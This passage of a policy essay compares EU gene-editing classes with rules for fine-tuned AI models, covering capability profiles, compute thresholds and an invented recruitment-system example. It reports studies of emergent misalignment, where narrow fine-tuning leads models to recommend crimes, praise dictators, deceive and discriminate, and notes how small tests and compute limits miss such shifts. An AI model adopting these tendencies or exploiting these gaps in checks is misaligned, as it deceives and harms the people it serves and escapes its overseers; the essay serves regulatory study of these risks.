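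Under the first method, testers give the original model tasks of graded difficulty and estimate the level it can handle in each of four broad cognitive domains. These levels make up its capability profile. The testers then profile the modified model in the same way and add up the differences between the two profiles, counting a loss the same as a gain. In the following invented example, a company fine-tunes a model twice.

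| Version | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Total difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | – |
| After the first fine-tune | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After the second fine-tune | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The first fine-tune changes the profile by 1 and the second by 2, so the final model differs from the original by 3. If the limit were 2.5, neither fine-tune alone would create a new model, but the two together would. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures of distance because successive changes add up, as long as a later one doesn't reverse an earlier one. In this example, the straight-line distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and the largest change in any one domain is 2, so both would fall below the limit. The sum catches gradual change only if testers compare each version with the original model. If they compared it with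 the previous version instead, a company could keep altering the model in small steps without ever reaching the limit.

The second way is to compare the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Some answers will match by chance, especially if both models are usually right, so the study recommends a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

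Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that the models agree no more than two independent models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures changes in confidence.

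The two methods can give opposite results. A fine-tuned model might answer as many questions correctly as before, but different ones, which would lower its CAPA score but leave its profile unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because they reflect broad changes and depend less on which questions the testers choose. Regulators could also use the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

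But a capability profile records what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Fine-tuning could make a model willing to help with crimes it used to refuse to discuss, without changing any of the four levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the details to future work. This is a serious gap for a regulator concerned with safety, because the preferred method may miss the changes that matter most.

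Some threshold is unavoidable because even an unmodified model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, but the study sets none for either method. It treats the choice as one for policymakers and lawyers, since no technical fact settles how different a model must be to count as new. The study also lacked data on how many modified models would count as new at each possible threshold. A regulator would need those data to know whether to expect ten cases a year or ten thousand.

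Testing every modified model would take time and money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues considered cheaper indicators, including compute, cost and the amount of training data. They concluded that nobody can take for granted how well these predict changes in behaviour. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, needs less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill or some knowledge is much easier than adding it. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers don't consider compute a useful measure of it.

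The study therefore proposes experiments for each common type of modification. Researchers would apply the modification to several models in varying amounts and measure how their capability profiles changed. They would set a limit on compute or another indicator only if that indicator predicted the change well. The study describes how to run these experiments but reports no results, so it offers no evidence on whether a third of the original compute is a sensible limit.

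## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the SDN classes and changes to AI models. Writers who connect gene technology with AI usually compare whole systems of regulation. For instance, IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends Australia's gene technology regulator as an example for AI. The nearest comparison, by Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz in the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, concerns genome editing in general. A comparison of the classes themselves therefore has to start from the laws.

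### Three changes to one model

Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. With the system already on the market, the firm considers three changes that its first assessment did not foresee:

- **Recent applications.** The firm trains the model on 10 million tokens of recent job applications. Many of its answers shift slightly.
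- **Career gaps.** The firm trains the model on 2 million tokens of examples that show it one specific behaviour, ignoring gaps in a candidate's career.
- **Image input.** The firm attaches an image encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers the model can process. It then trains the combination on 500 billion tokens of text and images, so that the system can read scanned CVs.

Training on recent applications resembles SDN-1, because the firm starts a change without specifying the result and has to test what it gets. The career-gap examples act somewhat like an SDN-2 template. Adding the image encoder resembles SDN-3, because the encoder is a large piece of new material.

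| Change | Nearest class | Share of original compute | Substantial modification of the system? | Change in the model's capability profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applications | SDN-1 | 1/1,500,000 | Possibly, if accuracy shifts between groups | Probably slight |
| Career gaps | SDN-2 | 1/7,500,000 | Probably, since different people reach the shortlist | Probably none |
| Image input | SDN-3 | 1/30 | Probably, since the system handles a new kind of data | Depends on whether the tests include images |

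All three changes use far less than a third of the original compute, so none would count as a significant change in the model under the Commission's indicator. The image training uses the most, at 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a tenth of that limit. The career-gap change uses the least, but it is one of the two most likely to require a new assessment of the recruitment system.

Sorting model changes into SDN classes is misleading. A nuclease cuts at a chosen place, while fine-tuning can slightly alter every weight in a 70-billion-weight model. A light fine-tune would be an enormous edit if measured by the number of changes. Fine-tuning is more like irradiating seeds, which scatters mutations across the genome, and breeders then select the good plants. EU law exempts irradiation because of its long safety record, but fine-tuning has no comparable record.

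The SDN-2 comparison is also loose. A DNA template specifies the letters at one spot, whereas training examples specify a behaviour and the training process determines the weights. Model editing, which makes a targeted change inside the model, is a closer counterpart, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current editing tools as limited in effectiveness.

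The class can depend on an engineering choice. If the firm taught the model to ignore career gaps by training a small set of added weights, the change would look like an insertion, though the model might behave the same way after ordinary fine-tuning. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) gives a better reason to care about how a developer makes a change. The developer can restore the original model by removing a separate module, but needs a saved copy of the whole model to undo changes spread through its layers.

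### Size and effect

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small, narrow fine-tune could change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other things. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

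This effect is called emergent misalignment. If each example had 500 tokens, the training set would total 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of the training data for the model in the recruitment example. Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's safeguards, which is why *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists missed cases as a drawback of thresholds based on compute or data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, review later experiments that produced the effect with incorrect advice, with training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which every example looked innocuous. They then ran a larger comparison of their own, fine-tuning eight models on each of thirteen datasets with the same settings. Before and after, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left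 out questions on the subject of the training data. Their score expresses the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

score = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution, because the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched and the Ministral model lost some general competence. Part of the Ministral model's score may therefore reflect mistakes rather than bad tendencies.

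The controls produced the most useful result for regulators. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. This must have taken roughly as much compute, but the scores stayed near zero. An official who saw only the compute figures could not have told the harmful fine-tunes from the harmless ones.

Repeating a fine-tune can also give a different result. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained a small language model many times to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Most versions scored about 97%, but roughly one in five missed the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. These were narrow classifiers, so the failure rate may not carry over to general-purpose models.

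Some herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme called acetolactate synthase, and changing one letter of the gene for that enzyme can let a crop survive spraying. The effect is large because the enzyme is already essential to the plant. Emergent misalignment may have a similar explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate as high as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it behaved afterwards.

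A compute limit still has some merit, because skills are hard to add and a tiny fine-tune will rarely turn a weak model into one of the most capable. Compute may therefore be a fair guide to new capabilities but a poor guide to new tendencies. Domingues and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so their results can't show how the harm grows with more training. Repeating their comparison with varying amounts of harmful and harmless data would show whether any compute limit separates harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning.

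### A familiar baseline

The EU bases its limits for plants on what breeding could produce. In the podcast by Sullivan and colleagues, the law professor Alta Charo describes a similar approach to food in the United States. Producers only have to give notice before selling foods that are basically the same as existing ones, while truly novel foods go through a long process first. The original model could serve as a baseline for AI, which has no centuries of breeding to compare against.

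The original model is a better baseline in one respect, because testers can run it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest keeping a copy of the original so that investigators can trace a harmful answer. If the original doesn't give that answer under the same test conditions, the modification is probably responsible. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give an invented example of a medical chatbot that correctly tells people to seek urgent help 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%, and a later instruction to reason step by step lowers it to 20%. Testing only the final version would reveal the poor performance but not which change caused it.

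This baseline is weak because the original model may itself be unsafe. People have eaten conventional potatoes for centuries, while an AI model may be a few months old, and the AI Act requires documentation rather than safety approval for most general-purpose models. A modified model could closely match the original and share all its faults. Breeding also provides a range of past variation to compare against, rather than a single original, although the argument over the EU's limits showed that even this range can be disputed.

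Regulators could build a similar range for AI by testing several hundred ordinary fine-tunes and recording how far each one's behaviour moved from the original model's. A modification outside that range would need a closer look. This would base the limit on evidence, but a common change is not necessarily safe. Regulators would also have to use records of later incidents to check that fine-tunes inside the range caused less trouble than those outside it.

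Another option is the "predetermined change control plan", which a 2022 law allows medical device manufacturers to submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company that sells software for spotting wrist fractures might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it still found at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set.

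The AI Act's exemption for foreseen changes to high-risk systems works on the same principle, but it is difficult to extend to general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such models have no intended purpose in the AI Act's sense, so it is hard to say which tests would be enough. A fracture detector has an obvious measure of success, but a general-purpose model could pass every test in its plan and still give harmful answers on a subject the plan doesn't cover, as the insecure-code experiment suggests.

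The original provider could still write a plan for its customers that covers, for example, fine-tuning on certain types of data followed by a fixed set of tests. The safety of such a plan would depend on how often models that passed those tests failed much broader ones. The evidence from Domingues and colleagues is discouraging. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their longer test. A recruitment firm that relied on the eight questions would have missed the rise in discrimination, the problem that mattered most to it.

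### Checking the change

A laboratory can sequence an edited plant and see whether an insertion is longer than 20 DNA letters. It often can't tell how the change arose, so a dishonest breeder could pass off an edit as a natural mutation and skip verification. But if the breeder declares the edit, officials can check the plant itself against the main conditions for category 1.

AI weights are in some ways easier to compare than genomes. An inspector with both versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other and find every number that changed. But the inspector can't tell from the difference how much compute the modifier used, because a long run of small adjustments can move the weights as far as a short run of large ones. The Commission's one-third rule therefore depends on logs, invoices and the modifier's honesty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that a firm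 could stop just below a compute threshold or structure its training to reduce the compute recorded.

Public records of fine-tuning are often incomplete. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards, or published descriptions, of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The main training settings were listed for 65% of 200 models drawn at random, but for only 34% of the 100 most downloaded. Regulators can demand better records from companies that know they are near the limit, but a company far below it has little reason to keep any.

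Following the plant example, inspectors would test the finished model instead of reviewing its history. This would also cover quantisation, which a compute rule misses. But inspectors can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Biologists face the same problem with DNA, but they know what many genes do. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that current methods can't adequately explain why a model's behaviour changed between versions. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on behavioural tests, which cost more and can miss things.

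In a blind trial, researchers could give inspectors pairs of models, some with harmful modifications, and compare how many the inspectors identified from the weights, from behavioural tests and from training records. If the records added little, regulators would have a weak case for basing the rule on them.

### Small changes in sequence

The EU regulation counts the edits in the plant the breeder releases. Changes the breeder made and then removed don't count. Splitting the work among several laboratories doesn't lower the count, because any further editing requires a new verification of the whole plant. But the Commission's rule for AI can fail to cover a series of modifications by different firms.

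Counting all the training since the original release would close this gap, but it could be unfair. If the first firm used 30% of the original compute, the second would cross the limit by adding just over 3%, and would take on a provider's duties for a change one-ninth the size of the first firm's. A breeder who starts with a plant near its limit on edits has the same problem. This is easier for breeders to accept because they can sequence the plant first, whereas a firm that downloads a fine-tuned model may have no way to find out how much training it has already had.

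The plant rule also has a gap, since the offspring of two category 1 plants is allowed to exceed the limit on edits. The counterpart in AI is model merging, which combines the weights of two fine-tuned models, for instance by averaging them. Merging needs almost no compute, so the one-third rule would hardly ever apply to it. The exemption for crossing makes some sense because breeders have crossed plants for thousands of years, but merged models have no such history. Regulators shouldn't copy this part of the plant rule without evidence that merging two acceptable models reliably produces another acceptable model.

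Adding up compute could also exaggerate the change, because a later fine-tune may reverse an earlier one. Comparing the final model's behaviour with the original's avoids both problems. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how long chains of modification usually are. A rule that applies to each modifier separately will do little harm if most models on the sharing platforms are one step from an original, but it could miss a great deal if chains of five or ten steps are common.

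### Excluded traits and excluded capabilities

The EU's list of excluded traits keeps even a one-letter edit out of category 1 if it is meant to give herbicide tolerance. AI regulators could similarly list capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, that always trigger new duties. A firm that fine-tuned a model for one of these purposes would then become a provider, no matter how little compute it used.

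Such a list would target small but dangerous changes while leaving thousands of harmless fine-tunes alone. Hacker and Holweg propose a broader version that combines a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. Microsoft already has a comparable internal programme, according to Daniel Kluttz, who runs it. Regardless of the size of the technical change, product teams must report a system for review if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or harm human rights.

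One objection is that the EU's list of plant traits depends on what the developer intended. That works fairly well for herbicide tolerance, which breeders seldom produce by accident and can test for by spraying the plant. A similar test for AI would not catch emergent misalignment, because a firm that trains a model on poor code or bad advice may not know that the model will also start to deceive people. Intention is also ambiguous in AI, since a model fine-tuned to find software flaws can serve a company's security team or a criminal.

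A list of dangerous capabilities might also cover the wrong changes. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons increased least, with an average score of no more than 0.18 for any model. Deception increased in every model and was the largest change for nine of the thirteen datasets. The deception scores are harder to interpret because the models already deceived often before fine-tuning, but a list limited to weapons and hacking would leave deception out.

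A regulator who borrowed the idea would therefore need to list tendencies as well as capabilities, and test for them rather than rely on a declaration of intent. Researchers could check whether even this would be enough by applying a draft list to fine-tuned models already in use and comparing the models it covered with those that later caused harm.
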